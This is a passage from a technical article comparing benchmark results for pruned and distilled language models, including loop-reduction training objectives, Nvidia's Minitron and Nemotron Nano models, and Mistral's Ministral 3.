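The table shows the share of outputs that loop, followed by perplexity. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B continued Wikipedia passages, while the instruction-tuned model replied to instructions.

| Training after pruning | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
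|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 7.3%, 21.69 | 1.13%, 13.90 | 1.97%, 25.65 |
| Standard distillation and RePAIR | 2.23%, 22.05 | 0.50%, 13.95 | 0.63%, 25.86 |
| FOCUS | 1.73%, 22.32 | 0.13%, 15.41 | 0.73%, 26.54 |
| FOCUS and RePAIR | 0.57%, 23.12 | 0.00%, 15.50 | 0.23%, 26.20 |

Together, the two objectives removed more than nine-tenths of the loops in Llama-3.1-8B and raised its perplexity by about 7%. Perplexity rose 12% for Llama-2-13B, a large increase given that only about one output in a hundred looped to begin with. RePAIR alone provides much of the benefit with a smaller increase in perplexity. Accuracy on a set of standard tests changed by no more than about a point in all three models.

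Reducing loops did not always produce text that a judge model preferred. The judge chose outputs from standard distillation and FOCUS equally often, 40.1% of the time each, with the rest tied. Adding RePAIR to FOCUS produced a small advantage, 41.4% to 36.0%. More than 90% of outputs from standard distillation had no loops, so removing loops could change only a small share of the comparisons.

### A hundred billion tokens

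Companies train pruned models far more than the studies described so far. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* describes how Nvidia trained two half-size versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Minitron-Depth and Minitron-Width. Nvidia didn't have Llama's training data, so it first trained the original model on about 100 billion tokens from its own collection to make it a better teacher on that text. It then trained each pruned model on 94 billion tokens using standard distillation.

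An earlier Nvidia paper, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), recommends matching the original model's internal vectors as well as its final probabilities when pruning removes many layers. Here Nvidia matched only the final probabilities, even for the model that had lost half its layers, so the depth-pruned model might have done better with the same amount of training.

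Nvidia's distilled models went through further training, which it calls alignment, and the finished models scored very differently. This training consisted of fine-tuning on maths and code, fine-tuning on instructions, and two rounds of training on preferences between answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and some of the finished Llama's figures come from Meta.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Depth, distilled | Width, distilled | Llama-3.1-8B, finished | Depth, finished | Width, finished |
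|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.6 | 16.8 | 41.2 | 83.8 | 71.1 | 79.8 |
| MMLU | 65.3 | 58.7 | 60.5 | 69.4 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| MBPP | 42.3 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 72.8 | 60.3 | 65.1 |
| HumanEval | 24.8 | – | – | 72.6 | 42.7 | 47.0 |
| IFEval | – | – | – | 80.4 | 66.8 | 79.5 |

The depth-pruned model kept 35% of the original Llama model's GSM8K score after distillation and 85% after alignment, so a low score after distillation doesn't mean the ability is permanently lost. But recovery varied by benchmark. The finished depth-pruned model kept only 59% of the original's HumanEval score, and neither pruned model's MMLU score changed much during alignment.

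Shrestha and colleagues tested the depth-pruned checkpoint that Nvidia released, which was distilled but did not go through the alignment stages. After they fine-tuned it on the original model's answers to general instructions, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, a harder version of the coding test. They report these as 49.2% and 34.3% of the original scores. The GSM8K figure implies an original score of 48.6%, the same as Nvidia's for the base Llama. In their other experiments, Shrestha and colleagues measured 79.3% for the instruction-tuned Llama, and the pruned model's score is only 30% of that.

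As with their arithmetic test on this model, they treat the result as suggestive because Nvidia's methods differ from theirs. They also note that Nvidia got its stronger scores only after the alignment stages. Their result shows that 94 billion tokens of distillation plus a small general fine-tune don't restore this model's maths ability, but not that the missing layers made recovery impossible. Nvidia's higher GSM8K score doesn't show that the finished model can do the one-digit sums that the distilled one failed, because Nvidia didn't report a separate arithmetic test.

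The published accounts also differ on the size of the training run. Nvidia reports 94 billion tokens, while von Rad and colleagues report 200 billion. They may have added the roughly 100 billion tokens used to prepare the original model, but they don't explain the figure. They also argue that Low-Rank Clone achieved better results with a tenth of the training, but its 20 billion tokens are closer to a fifth of Nvidia's figure.

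### Recently released models and the missing test

Nvidia has continued to release models made by pruning and distillation. The 9-billion-weight base model in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* comes from a 12-billion-weight parent that replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which need less compute and carry information forward in a running summary. Nvidia removed six of the parent's 62 layers and narrowed the rest, then distilled the result on about 480 billion tokens, compared with the 20 trillion used to train the parent.

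| Test | 12-billion parent | 9-billion pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| MATH | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| AIME 2024, at least one right answer in 32 tries | 56.7% | 30.0% |
| HumanEval+ | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| MMLU | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, up to ten options | 64.0% | 59.4% |

This model recovered much better than the research models, after milder pruning and far more training. It kept almost all of its school maths ability but solved nine of the 30 AIME problems, while its parent solved 17. Thirty problems is a small sample, but the gap suggests that GSM8K has become too easy to show what the model lost.

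Nvidia trained a reasoning version separately, with about 136 billion tokens of distillation mixed with reinforcement learning. One stage improved instruction-following but lowered the MMLU-Pro score, which recovered after distillation on another 0.4 billion tokens. Such a quick recovery suggests that reinforcement learning had made the answers harder for the model to retrieve without removing them.

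The pruned model's published base scores don't include a closed-book fact test such as TriviaQA. The knowledge tests, including OpenBookQA, are multiple choice. The report includes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, but its table gives a score only for the 12-billion-parameter model.

NVIDIA made the next model in the line, *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* (2026), by pruning the reasoning version of the 9-billion-parameter model. The pruning removed a quarter of the layers and reduced the width. NVIDIA then retrained the model on 213 billion tokens before further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. NVIDIA calls the model highly competitive at avoiding hallucinations, but doesn't name the test behind this claim in the text of the announcement.

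*Ministral 3* does report closed-book results for Mistral AI's pruned models. Mistral AI pruned and distilled in stages during a single pass through the training data, so no stage repeated text from an earlier one. This retraining used more than ten times as many tokens as Minitron's, but it still left the gap described in the section on recall.
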